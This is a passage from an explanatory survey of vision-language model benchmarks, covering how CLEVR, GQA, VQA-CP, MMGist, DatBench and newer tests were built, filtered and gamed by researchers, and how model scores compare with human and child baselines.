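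To test how far the skill extended, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues kept the CLEVR images and replaced the questions. They asked workers to write questions that would be hard for a smart robot, much as VQA's makers had, but allowed only answers that occur in CLEVR. A version of their model that scored 95.4% on the generated questions scored 54.0% on the human ones. Training on human questions raised the second score to 66.6%. Some of the new questions used unfamiliar words or needed operations that CLEVR doesn't have, and people use "left" and "right" more loosely than CLEVR, which defines them geometrically. Since the images were no harder, much of the original score depended on the question templates.

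### GQA: the same method with photographs

Hudson and Manning (2019) built *GQA* to combine CLEVR's control with real images. They started from 113,018 photographs in which people had marked the objects, their properties and their relations. A program used these annotations and 524 question patterns to generate over 22 million questions, each with a list of reasoning steps.

Hudson and Manning removed questions with common answers until the distribution was flatter, but kept the answers in the same order of frequency. If 80% of the questions about apples had the answer "red" and 20% "green", for instance, they might reduce the split to 60 and 40. Evening out the answers completely would have been unrealistic, with apples blue as often as red. They balanced the answers both within broad groups, such as all colour questions, and within narrow ones, such as the colours of apples. The balanced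 set has 1.7 million questions.

| Who answered | All questions | Open questions | Yes/no and either/or questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the narrow group | 31.3% | 17.0% | 47.5% |
| Question-only network | 41.1% | 22.7% | 61.9% |
| Best model at publication | 54.1% | 38.9% | 71.2% |
| People | 89.3% | 87.4% | 91.2% |

The best model, MAC, had scored 98.9% on CLEVR. On GQA it beat a network that never saw the photographs by only 13 points, and it trailed people by much more. GQA was therefore much harder than CLEVR, but guessing from the question still helped, partly because Hudson and Manning had deliberately kept some real-world regularities.

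Their generator also made it possible to check whether a model's answers are consistent. If a model correctly answers that there is a red apple to the left of a plate, it should also answer that the plate is to the right of the apple. After answering a question correctly, people got 98.4% of such follow-up questions right, and MAC got 81.6%. These scores use the same idea as the group marking in the previous section, but a program finds the linked questions.

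Exact marking is harder with photographs. A rendered scene contains what its file lists, but people who annotate photographs miss some objects and mislabel others. *CHIRP* (2025) checked 100 random GQA questions and found wrong reference answers for nine of them. Because the sample is small, the error rate for the whole dataset could be anywhere from about 3 to 15%, but even the lower figure is enough to make comparisons between close models unreliable. *CHIRP* concludes that two models within 3% of each other on GQA could be equally good. Many of the 10.7% of human answers marked wrong may also have been correct.

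### Changing the answers between training and test

Balancing is meant to remove the patterns that a model could learn. Another approach is to leave them in the training data and design the test so that they mislead the model.

CLEVR controlled which colours appeared with which shapes. In one set of training images, every cube was grey, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder was red, green, purple or cyan. In the test images, the cubes and cylinders swapped colours. The best early model's accuracy on questions about their colours fell from 85% to 51%, but it stayed about the same for spheres, whose colours had not changed. The model had apparently learned to use shape as a clue to colour.

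Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, applied the principle to questions about photographs. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors". They grouped the public training and validation questions of a VQA dataset by their opening words and correct answer. For example, "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" formed one group, and those with the answer "black" another. Each group went entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. The researchers also made sure that nearly all the words in the test questions appeared in the training questions. In the first version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions was "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

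The second version reorganises the balanced VQA dataset, and every model did much worse on it:

| Model | Ordinary split | VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the opening words | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Question-only network | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| Neural module network | 51.6% | 27.5% |
| Stacked attention network | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| Winner of the 2016 contest | 59.7% | 36.3% |

On yes-or-no questions, the contest winner fell from 77.9% to 41.0%, which is worse than tossing a coin. But its lead over the question-only network rose from 16.7 to 20.4 points, so it was still using the images, together with a language prior that was now usually wrong.

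Hudson and Manning thought this penalty might be unfair. A person who can't quite make out the colour of a plate would sensibly guess "white" if most plates they had seen were white. VQA-CP penalises that guess even though the model has no indication that the answers have changed. The drop is good evidence that models relied on the prior, but it doesn't show that relying on it was a mistake.

### How researchers gamed VQA-CP

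VQA-CP became the standard test for methods meant to reduce language priors, and scores rose steadily. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) found that many of the improvements came from knowing how the test was made. Answers that were common in training were rare in the test, and vice versa, so a method could score well by avoiding the answers that were common in training.

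To show this, they wrote a program that never looks at the image. It counts the training answers for each set of opening words and then answers at random, with probabilities proportional to one over the counts. If 80% of the training answers are "yes", the weights for "yes" and "no" are $1/0.8$ and $1/0.2$, so it says "yes" 20% of the time and "no" 80% of the time. The last column of the table gives accuracy on 8,000 questions that the researchers held back from the training set, where the answers followed the old pattern:

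| Method | VQA-CP, all | VQA-CP, yes/no | VQA-CP, numbers | Held-back questions, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 38.8% | 43.0% | 12.2% | 64.7% |
| Random answers with inverted probabilities | 31.8% | 83.3% | 49.3% | 24.4% |
| Ordinary model, first choice always rejected | 40.6% | 82.4% | 27.6% | 30.9% |
| Training with mismatched images, strong setting | 55.4% | 83.9% | 41.6% | 54.2% |
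| Best published method in the comparison | 52.0% | 72.6% | 31.1% | not reported |

Random answers beat every published method in the comparison on yes-or-no and number questions, but they were almost never right on the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers to guess.

The fourth method is closer to the published ones. During training, it also pairs each question with the wrong image and penalises the model for giving the usual answer. A strong penalty gave the highest overall score on VQA-CP but lowered the score on the held-back questions by 10 points.

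Researchers had missed such losses for two reasons. VQA-CP has no official validation set for choosing a model's settings, so almost all researchers chose them by the test score, which rewards inversion even if nobody intends it. They also checked ordinary performance by retraining on the balanced VQA dataset, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common and there is little to invert, so the strong penalty seemed to lower the score by fewer than 3 points. VQA-CP is an unusually clear example of researchers' tendency to "teach to the test", which Stuart Geman had described to Brown University in 2015.

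Teney and colleagues still considered the benchmark useful. They recommended testing the same trained model on both kinds of questions and concentrating on those that don't ask for a number or a yes or no. On these, a milder penalty raised VQA-CP accuracy from 44.0% to 46.0% and lowered accuracy on the held-back questions by 2.3 points. They treated this small gain as a possible real improvement in generalisation.

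### What the split can show about general models

VQA-CP inverts the answer statistics only between its own training and test sets. A general vision-language model that has not trained on the benchmark has learned from other data which answers are likely, and the split does nothing to contradict that. For example, such a model would not treat "skiing" as an unlikely answer to a "What sport" question. It may do well on VQA-CP because it uses the image, because the answers it favors happen to fit the test set, or because the questions were in its training data. The last is a real possibility, since VQA-CP took both its training and test questions from public datasets with published answers.

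The groups can still be useful for sorting results. If a model does much better on questions whose answer is common for their opening words than on other questions, it may be relying on a prior. However, unusual answers may also be harder to see, so this comparison needs a control, such as pairs of images with different answers to the same question.

A stronger experiment would train a general model on deliberately skewed data and measure how much of the skew it learns. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, did this with text-only tasks. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, they selected the test items that were hardest for a model that saw only the second sentence. A language model trained on the full training set scored 79.7% on these items. When trained only on items whose answers could usually be guessed from the second sentence,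 it scored 68.2%. A random training set of the same size gave 79.7%, so the skew caused the 11.5-point drop.

Reif and Schwartz argue that balancing a training set leaves subtle patterns that are hard to find, while exaggerating the patterns reveals a model's dependence on them. CLEVR's "fewer than" questions fit the first claim. The experiment measures how easily training misleads a model, not how much the finished model relies on priors in ordinary use.

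### Endless questions from a few templates

Generated tests come closest to meeting both original requirements. The program that draws the scene also computes the answer, so nobody has to annotate anything. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of visual benchmarks, credits CLEVR's design with less ambiguity than photographs and with separate scores for skills such as counting and comparison. The makers can also generate new items after a model's release, so the model can't have memorised them. Human-written questions usually need a private test set for the same protection.

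But new items from an old generator follow the same templates. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues estimated that CLEVR contains about 450,000 different programs, and their model learned to handle almost all of them from 18,000 examples. The guessable answers in VSI-Bench, described earlier, also came from templates. Generating another million questions would protect against memorising individual answers, but a model could still learn how the generator works.

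Researchers still use the method in narrower tests, such as VI-Probe's altered illusions and the flags and game boards that Vo and colleagues drew with code. The general models that did badly on these tests had presumably not trained on their templates, unlike the systems that solved CLEVR. If developers start training on similar drawings, scores may rise as fast as they did on CLEVR. Researchers will then again need people to write questions that the generator could not have produced and to check the answers, which is the work the generator was supposed to save.

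## Filtering and repairing existing benchmarks

People have already written hundreds of thousands of questions about real images, so several groups have cleaned up old benchmarks instead of making new ones. They deleted items that models can answer without the image, items that nearly every model gets right, and items with faulty reference answers.

The first large effort was MMStar, the 1,500-item benchmark whose remaining shortcuts Degtiarev and colleagues later audited. To build it, *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) ran eight text-only language models on 22,401 items from six benchmarks and kept the 11,607 that no more than two models answered correctly. Three experts then chose 1,500 of these by hand, 250 for each of six skills.

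For 57.2% of the items in ScienceQA and 46.2% of those in AI2D, a benchmark of school science diagrams, at least six of the eight models gave the right answer without the image. On MMStar, all eight scored below the 24.6% expected from guessing. The MMStar paper interprets these low scores as a sign that the new items need their images, but the items were chosen partly because these models got them wrong. The highest text-only score on MMStar, 26.4%, came from Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small model that was not used in the filtering.

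### MMGist

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, pooled 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks and applied three filters in turn:

1. Remove items that models can answer from the text. Five models from different companies answered each item eight times without the image. The researchers deleted yes-or-no items with an average accuracy above 80% and other items with one above 50%. This removed 9,465 items, or 40.7% of the pool, and left 13,785.
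2. Remove saturated items. Twelve vision-language models, from small to flagship, answered each remaining item eight times with the image. The researchers deleted items with an average accuracy above 90%, which left 8,831.
3. Review suspicious items. Simple rules flagged 5,477 items, such as those that all 12 models got wrong. Five models judged each one, saw one another's verdicts and judged it again. If at least three found it faulty, human experts made the final decision. They removed 1,569 items, which left 7,262.

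The review was necessary because faulty items tend to survive this kind of filtering, as with He and Chen's VAD-R. The 1,569 faulty items made up 6.7% of the original pool but 17.8% of the items left before the review. Still, most items that look impossible seem to be sound. Of the 695 original items that none of the 12 models ever answered correctly, people confirmed faults in only 27.8%.

The share of items that survived all three filters ranged from 15.7% for MMMU to 96.0% for ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles designed to be impossible for the models of its time. The 84% of MMMU items that the filters removed are not necessarily bad questions. Some are just easy for current models. Others test knowledge, which Brown and colleagues thought explained most of the models' success on MMMU without the images. A medical question that a well-read student can answer without the picture may still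 be a good test of medical knowledge, even though it is a poor test of vision.

### DatBench

Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, built a similar collection, DatBench, from 33 datasets. They used 27 models that are small by current standards, with one to ten billion parameters. They also repaired items where they could. For example, removing the answer options from AI2D lowered the models' average accuracy from 77.6% to 40.5%.

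All 27 models then answered the items without images. For most free-answer items, the researchers discarded the item if any model answered it correctly. Multiple-choice items are easier to guess, so the researchers set the cut-off at five to eight models, depending on the dataset. They used cut-offs of four and six for two counting benchmarks, because the answers are usually small numbers.

The filter removed 54% of all items and 72% of those in the "general" category. About 97% of that category came from the balanced version of VQA, where the one-model rule applied. This rule is very harsh on yes-or-no questions because it removes any question that one of the 27 models answers "yes" and another answers "no", whatever the right answer is. The 72% therefore measures how often at least one of the 27 models was right, and a single model would have answered fewer of the questions blind.

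The filter also undoes the balancing. Suppose a pair of items asks whether a hydrant is red, once for a red hydrant and once for a white and orange one, and every model answers "yes" without the image. The filter deletes the item with the red hydrant and keeps the other, so the likely answer goes from being right half the time to always being wrong. A model could then gain points by avoiding likely answers, as researchers' methods did on VQA-CP.

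Next, GPT-5.2 reviewed the items that all 27 models had failed. Its rejections removed 42% of the items in the spatial category, nearly all of them about driving and surveillance images. GPT-5.2 had instructions to reject an item when in doubt, so some of the rejected items were probably sound. On MMMU-Pro, it rejected 420 of the 855 items it reviewed (49%). By comparison, people confirmed faults in 27.8% of MMGist's unsolved items, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of items are different.

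Finally, the researchers selected the items that best separate strong models from weak ones. For each item, they calculated the correlation between getting it right and a model's overall performance, and kept the items with the highest correlations. This correlation is undefined for items that every model fails, so they reserved up to 20% of the places for unsolved items that GPT-5.2 had approved.

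### The same ranking with lower scores

Yuan and colleagues ran 27 models on the original pool and MMGist. The average score was 20.3 points lower on MMGist, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. The top four models kept their places, and 21 of the 27 moved by at most one place.

| Model | Original pool | Rank | MMGist | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3% | 1 | 65.2% | 1 |
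| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 5 | 49.8% | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.6% | 6 | 54.1% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 18 | 30.3% | 22 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 39.7% | 27 | 24.2% | 26 |

So the old tests ranked the models well but overstated their ability to use images. It is hard to say by how much, because the 20.3-point drop has two causes. Filtering removed items that models could answer without the image, which had inflated their scores. It also removed easy items, which lowers scores even if those items measured visual ability fairly. For example, a model that gets all of 50 easy items and 20 of 50 hard ones right scores 70% on the whole test, but 40% once the easy items are removed.

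A benchmark's ranking of models is also easy to preserve. Joshi and colleagues found that random subsets of a benchmark quickly reproduce its ranking when the models differ widely in ability, as theirs did. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, the original scores ranged from 39.7% to 77.3%, so almost any large selection of items would put the best models near the top. The ranking also doesn't show what the models are good at. Models with more knowledge also tend to have better visual perception, so a test of either could produce much the same ranking.

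Rankings of models with similar scores are less stable. GPT-5 led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 0.4 points before the filtering and trailed it by 4.3 points afterwards. Someone choosing between the two would therefore pick a different model depending on whether they used the original or the filtered test, despite the correlation of 0.98.

The ranking of models on a reduced benchmark tends to correlate more strongly with the ranking on the full benchmark when the same models help to choose the items. Kang and Lee (2026), in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*, reduced 386,324 items from 43 benchmarks to 9,377. The resulting ranking of 30 models had a correlation of 0.959 with the ranking from all the items that had passed an initial cleaning. When they chose the items with half of the models and ranked the other half, the correlation averaged 0.892.

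Yuan and colleagues also report that MMGist separates models 78% better than the original pool, measured by the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their average. The standard deviation rose only about 20%, from 9.6 to 11.5 points. The rest of the increase comes from a lower average score.

### Good items lost to lucky guesses

Like B-Clean, these filters delete some sound items by chance. If a model guesses at random, without the images, on 1,000 sound four-option items, it gets about 250 right, and a filter that deletes every item it answered correctly will remove those sound items. The model will score about 25% again on the remaining 750 if it guesses afresh, so the filter has achieved nothing. But if it repeats its earlier answers, it will score 0%, which makes the filter look completely successful.

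How many sound items a filter loses depends on its rule. The table includes a rule from *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026), which filtered a text-only law exam by asking one model each question eight times with the options in random order. The percentages assume that all guesses are independent.

| An item goes if | Sound four-option items lost |
|---|---|
| One model guesses it once | 25% |
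| At least 3 of 8 models are right (MMStar) | 32% |
| More than 6 of 27 models are right (DatBench, several multiple-choice sets) | 53% |
| At least 5 of 8 answers from one model are right (Ovcharov) | 2.7% |
| More than half of 40 answers from five models are right (MMGist) | under 0.1% |

DatBench's cut-off of six correct answers discards about half of all sound four-option items, because 27 guessers will get such an item right 6.75 times on average. Raising the cut-off to eleven would reduce the loss to about 2%.

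Models' guesses are correlated in practice, since models often pick the same wrong option. If all the models always made the same guess, every rule in the table would lose 25% of the sound items, because that guess would be right a quarter of the time. Actual losses probably fall between that and the figure in the table. Asking many times therefore protects well against random luck, but less well against a shared guess that happens to be right.

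### Filters that stop working

A filter can find only the clues that its own models can use. Ovcharov started with 11,990 four-option items from an exam for Ukrainian judges and showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options without the question. Haiku scored 38.3%, well above chance. On the 8,128 items that remained after filtering, it scored 20.4%. But GPT-5.6, which was not used for filtering, scored 51.5% on the remaining items with the question still hidden, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. Most of the other models scored close to chance.

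The wrong options often misstate the law, so a model that knows the law well can presumably pick out the true statement. Ovcharov also checked whether the models had memorised the public exam by hiding one wrong option and asking the model to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 sometimes could, but when the question was withheld, they scored no higher on those items than on the others.

The exam had no images, but picture questions can have the same weakness. The five text-only models behind MMGist were mostly small and cheap, and a stronger model may well find clues they missed. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the items they kept will become saturated as models improve, and suggest repeating the process with newer models.

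Selecting against particular models can also be unfair to them. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of MMGist's five text-only models, fell further in the ranking than any other model. Of the other four, two rose, one fell and one kept its place, so there is no clear pattern. Readers can check for this effect only if they know which models a benchmark used for filtering. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a new benchmark of visual perception, also dropped items that models had already mastered, but the paper doesn't name the models or give the cut-off.

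Rankings seem to go out of date more slowly. Ok and colleagues used the 132 oldest models on a public leaderboard to choose five benchmarks that together reproduced the overall ranking. As they added newer models, up to a total of 203, the ranking from those five benchmarks still correlated at about 0.99 with the full one. But they chose whole benchmarks, and a selection of individual items may not stay accurate as long. In their initial cleaning, Ok and colleagues deleted items that every model got right but kept those that every model got wrong, because later models may solve them.

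### How many items a test needs

A smaller test is cheaper to run, but its scores are less certain. If a model's true accuracy is $s$ and the test has $n$ independent items, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. For two models tested on separate sets of items, the squared errors add up, which makes the margin on the difference about 1.4 times as wide. For models with a true accuracy of 70%, this gives:

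| Items | Margin on one score | Margin on a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points | ±12.7 points |
| 500 | ±4.0 points | ±5.7 points |
| 7,000 | ±1.1 points | ±1.5 points |

With 100 items, a 10-point lead could easily be luck. With 7,000, about the size of MMGist, a 2-point lead is probably real.

When two models answer the same items, the comparison is more precise, because only the items on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference. If two equally good models differ in this way on 20% of 500 items, the margin is ±3.9 points instead of ±5.7. But many benchmarks ask several questions about one image, and a model that misreads the image may answer them all incorrectly. This makes the true margins wider than the formula gives.

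Deleting easy items makes a test quicker to run but no better at telling two models apart. Suppose one model answers 40 more items correctly than another on a 2,000-item test, a lead of 2 percentage points. Deleting 1,000 items that both models get right halves the work of running the test and doubles the lead to 4 points, but it also doubles the margin of error.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula to decide whether a benchmark is saturated. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the standard error of the difference, and finds saturation in nearly half of 60 text-only benchmarks. To keep very large tests from dominating, it replaces $n$ with $\sqrt{n}$, so a test with 7,000 items counts as if it had 84. This adjustment is drastic, and with the ordinary formula only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in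 the same one of five saturation bands, although their order changes little.

### Contamination

Filtering can remove some of the items that a model has memorised, since a model that remembers an answer may not need the image. MMStar's makers tried to measure this contamination by comparing a vision-language model, run without images, with the text-only model underneath it:

$$\text{leakage} = \max(0,\; S_{\text{no image}} - S_{\text{text-only model}})$$

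Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, while its underlying language model scored 25.7%. "Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?" attributed such gaps to test items in the multimodal training data. But when the prompt included two worked examples, which make refusals and badly formatted answers less common, the language model scored 35.1%, reducing the gap from 17.9 points to 8.5. Some of the remaining gap may come from training on exam questions in general.

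A blind filter misses any item whose memorized answer a model produces only when given the picture. Private questions also protect against this kind of memorization, which is the main argument for them.

### Public and private tests

Models can memorise public test questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, give the example of GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. The new problems may have been harder, but a drop from ten to zero suggests memorisation. Developers can also deliberately train on public test items or close imitations of them.

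Making a test public lets outsiders check it. Relabelling LVBench required its questions and videos, and Brown and colleagues needed the full text of VSI-Bench to find its patterns. If a test is secret, readers have to trust that its owner has found the wrong answers and shortcuts, and they have to trust the owner's motives. Truong and colleagues point out that Scale AI runs private leaderboards and supplies training data to model developers, so its clients' training data could resemble its tests.

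Private questions are also hard to keep secret. To test a commercial model, researchers usually have to send every question to the company that runs it, which could store the questions and use them for training. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing private questions regularly. They also suggest publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so, as the makers of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, do.

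Developers can report only their best results even when the questions are private. According to Truong and colleagues, Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous chatbots' answers, and published only the strongest. If 27 versions each had a true accuracy of 70% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 74% on a 500-item test by luck alone. Limiting the number of attempts would help, whether the questions are public or private.

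Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets made little difference to saturation, but the evidence is weak because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Saturation is also a different problem from contamination. A private test can become saturated because models have learned the skill, and its high scores are then more believable than those on a public test.

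## Comparing models with people

Zitnick and colleagues wanted questions that people find easy and machines find hard. A low machine score means little if people do badly too, so the human score matters as much as the models' scores when judging a benchmark.

### What people scored on VQA

People who saw the photographs scored 83.3% on VQA. The scoring rule compares each answer with what other people wrote, so people can lose marks for choosing different words as well as for being wrong. On questions that began with "Why", they scored 21.5%. For example, when asked why a woman was holding an umbrella, three people who could see the picture wrote "sunny", "to block sun" and "uncertain".

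VQA's makers also had people answer 3,000 of the questions as multiple choice:

| How people answered | All | Yes/no | Numbers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In their own words | 80.6% | 94.8% | 78.5% | 69.7% |
| Multiple choice, average person | 88.5% | 94.4% | 85.0% | 84.6% |
| Multiple choice, majority of three people | 91.5% | 97.4% | 87.0% | 87.9% |

Giving people answer options made no real difference to their score on yes-or-no questions, but raised it by 15 points on the "other" questions, where the wording of an answer matters most. The human score on the same 3,000 questions varies by 11 points, depending on the format and on whether it measures one person's answers or the majority answer of three people.

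A model can beat people on VQA without seeing better than they do, because the scoring favors common wording. Suppose five of ten people answer "balance" and the other five express the same idea in five different ways. The first five get full marks and the others get nothing, so people average 50%. A model that answers "balance" scores 100%, and training on hundreds of thousands of such answers is a good way to learn which wording is most popular.

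In 2021, a system from Alibaba scored 81.26% on the balanced version of VQA, just above the human score of 80.83%. This was real progress, because a model that saw only the questions scored far lower. But the system had only given the crowd's usual answer slightly more often than a single member of the crowd did, which doesn't show that it could answer every question about a picture that a person could.

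### How old would you have to be?

The researchers also wanted to know how hard the questions were. They showed 10,000 of them to ten people each and asked how old someone would have to be to answer:

| Judged age | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 15.3% | "Is that a bird in the sky?" |
| 5–8 | 39.7% | "How many pizzas are shown?" |
| 9–12 | 28.4% | "Where was this picture taken?" |
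| 13–17 | 11.2% | "Is this a vegetarian meal?" |
| 18 or over | 5.5% | "How many calories are in this pizza?" |

Zitnick and colleagues warned that most people don't know enough about child development to judge correctly how old a child must be to answer a question. They used the age estimates only as a rough measure of difficulty and did not claim that toddlers could answer the questions rated at toddler level. Testing that would require a separate experiment with children.

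The longer VQA paper estimated that its best model performed as well as a child of 4.74 years. This figure is the average of the ages judged necessary to answer each question, weighted by the model's accuracy on that question. The unweighted average for the same questions was 8.98 years.

The estimate doesn't hold up. The model's accuracy fell only from 61% on the questions for the youngest group to 48% on those for adults, so a true weighted average would be between eight and nine years. But 4.74 is 53% of 8.98, and 53% is close to the model's overall accuracy. The researchers seem to have divided by the number of questions instead of by the sum of the weights:

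$$\text{"age"} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i t_i \approx \text{accuracy} \times \text{average judged age}$$

Here $a_i$ is the model's accuracy on question $i$ and $t_i$ is the question's judged age. By this formula, a program that answers "yes" to every question has an estimated age between two and three, and one that answers every question correctly, including the adult-level ones, has an estimated age below nine. The drop in accuracy from 61% to 48% is more useful because it shows that questions people considered much harder were only a little harder for the model.

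### Testing real children

Ten years later, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) did test children. For *BabyVision*, they collected 388 visual puzzles that need very little language or knowledge. They started from about 100 examples based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development, then searched the internet for similar images. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a proof of the answer for each image. Two experts checked every item, and the researchers discarded any still in dispute after revision.

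There are 22 types of puzzle, such as finding the odd one out, following a line through a tangle, counting stacked blocks and completing a pattern. In one puzzle, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro Preview switched lines at a crossing and matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins.

Gemini was still the best model in January 2026, with 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1% on the same 388 items. They scored 77.8% on unfolding cubes and 100% on counting blocks, where no model scored above 20.5%.

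The comparison with children is weaker. Twenty children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from one school, had 45 minutes to answer 20 of the items. Chen and colleagues report that most models did worse than the average three-year-old and that Gemini scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. On a 20-item test, that gap is four items. If the 20 items were a random sample of such puzzles, the margin of error on a score of 50% would be about 22 points either way. The results support the claim that young children can do many of these puzzles, but they are too imprecise to match a model to a particular age.

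### The scores half a year later

Models improved quickly. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared its new model with several rivals. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists the results, and the news site ProPakistani gives them by model. Some of the runs let the models write and run Python code, which they can use to enlarge or measure parts of an image:

| Model | BabyVision, with Python | ZeroBench, best of five attempts | ZeroBench, best of five, with Python | MMMU-Pro | MMMU-Pro, with Python |
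|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 23% | 46% | 81.2% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | 17% | 35% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | 23% | 41% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 22% | 41% | 81.2% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 17% | 34% | 78.9% | 82.7% |

The best BabyVision score had risen from 49.7% to 90.5% in six months, leaving it 3.6 points, or about 14 items, below the adults' score. Some of that rise must come from better models and some from Python, but the table has no BabyVision scores without Python, so the two effects can't be separated. A program that follows a line pixel by pixel solves the puzzle differently from a child who follows it by eye. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on whether the test is meant to measure early vision or the ability to solve visual problems by any means. Chen and colleagues also built 1,400 training puzzles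 by the same process, so practice material for this test is fairly easy to make.

Python helps most on ZeroBench, where it roughly doubles scores. Baseline scores are low because the benchmark's makers designed it to defeat the models of early 2025. The July comparison gives no human score for ZeroBench, so the benchmark is evidence only that its puzzles are hard for machines, not that they are easy for people.

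The ZeroBench scores also count a question as solved if any of five attempts is right. If a model has the same chance $p$ on every attempt at every question, its score is

$$1 - (1-p)^5$$

and a score of 23% corresponds to a $p$ of only 5%. If the model always solves the same questions and never the others, $p$ averages 23%. Its accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere in between. People usually get one attempt, so a best-of-five score shouldn't be compared with a human baseline.

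MMMU-Pro is close to saturation. Without Python, the five models are within 4.1 points of each other, and three are within half a point. The test has 1,730 questions, so the margin of error on each score is nearly 2 points. Vals AI has stopped running its version on new models. Python adds only 1.6 to 5.3 points here, presumably because most of the questions the models still miss need something other than a closer look at the image.

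### Humanity's Sixth Sense

In October 2026, Scale AI and the AI company Elorian released *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a benchmark on which models were still far behind people. It tests what people infer from a scene rather than what they see in it. Typical questions are whether a car would fit between two parked ones, which team has just won a rugby match, and which of several hot-air balloons on the ground needs the most inflating before launch.

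It is a serious attempt to meet both 2016 requirements. The questions have no answer options, to make shortcuts harder. Each question comes with a reference answer and a *rubric*, a list of points that an answer must contain, to make marking easier. A judge model, Claude Opus 5, compares the answer with the rubric without seeing the image, and gives a mark only if the answer contains every point. Changing the judge moved scores by a few points but did not change the ranking.

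The work lies in writing the questions. The researchers rejected any that a close-up of the image would settle, any that needed special expertise, and any on which the reviewers disagreed. Three rounds of review reduced the collection as follows:

| Stage | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| Written | 3,466 |
| After the first review | 1,164 |
| After the second | 559 |
| After the third | 522 |

Annotators wrote more than six tasks for each one that the researchers kept. Of the 522 tasks kept, 288 use an image and 234 use a silent video. Most rubrics (71.5%) have a single point, but longer ones can penalize an answer for omitting something the question didn't ask about. For example, one question asks why a woman in a workshop takes objects from the other workers. GPT-6 Astra, working with tools, correctly answered that she was inspecting the objects, but it got no mark because it didn't mention that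 she gave them back.

Twenty people answered the same questions in their own words. The table shows their scores and those of some of the 25 models:

| | All | Time and causes | Space and objects | Social | Context and patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1% | 97.0% | 94.9% | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 58.2% | 53.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6% | 55.2% | 45.8% | 36.4% | 47.4% |
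| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 44.0% | 44.9% | 34.8% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 43.3% | 37.5% | 40.0% | 48.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no image or video | 6.6% | 9.5% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 6.5% |

By October 22, Gemini 4 Argon had taken first place on Scale Labs' leaderboard with a score of 55.4%. It solved about nine more tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but the margin of error on each score is more than 4 points, so the two are effectively tied.

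The blind score is probably too low, because GPT-6 Astra had instructions in that run not to guess and to say when it lacked information. Some of the questions have only two possible answers, and a model that guessed would get about half of those right. Its correct answers look like luck, since it answered 67 tasks correctly at least once in three attempts but only four all three times. Even with more guessing, most of its 53.6% must depend on the images and videos.

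The researchers argue that more computation does little to close the gap with people, but the evidence for GPT-6 Astra is mixed. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised its score by 8 to 16 points in each of the four areas. Their most striking evidence is a 14-point drop between two of the higher settings on questions about what happened before the picture was taken. That drop is seven tasks out of 50, each attempted once, so it could easily be noise. On the videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.8% with 10 frames and 51.7% with 500, so part of the difficulty is how much of the video a model receives.

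### Why the models failed, and what tools fixed

The researchers sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by main cause. They attributed 53% to misreading something visible, 41% to missing something the scene only implied, and 5% to faulty reasoning from correct facts. The 53% is a little surprising for a benchmark that was supposed to exclude questions of pure perception. But a model that mistakes which way a diver is facing will draw the wrong conclusion about what the diver can see, even if it reasons well.

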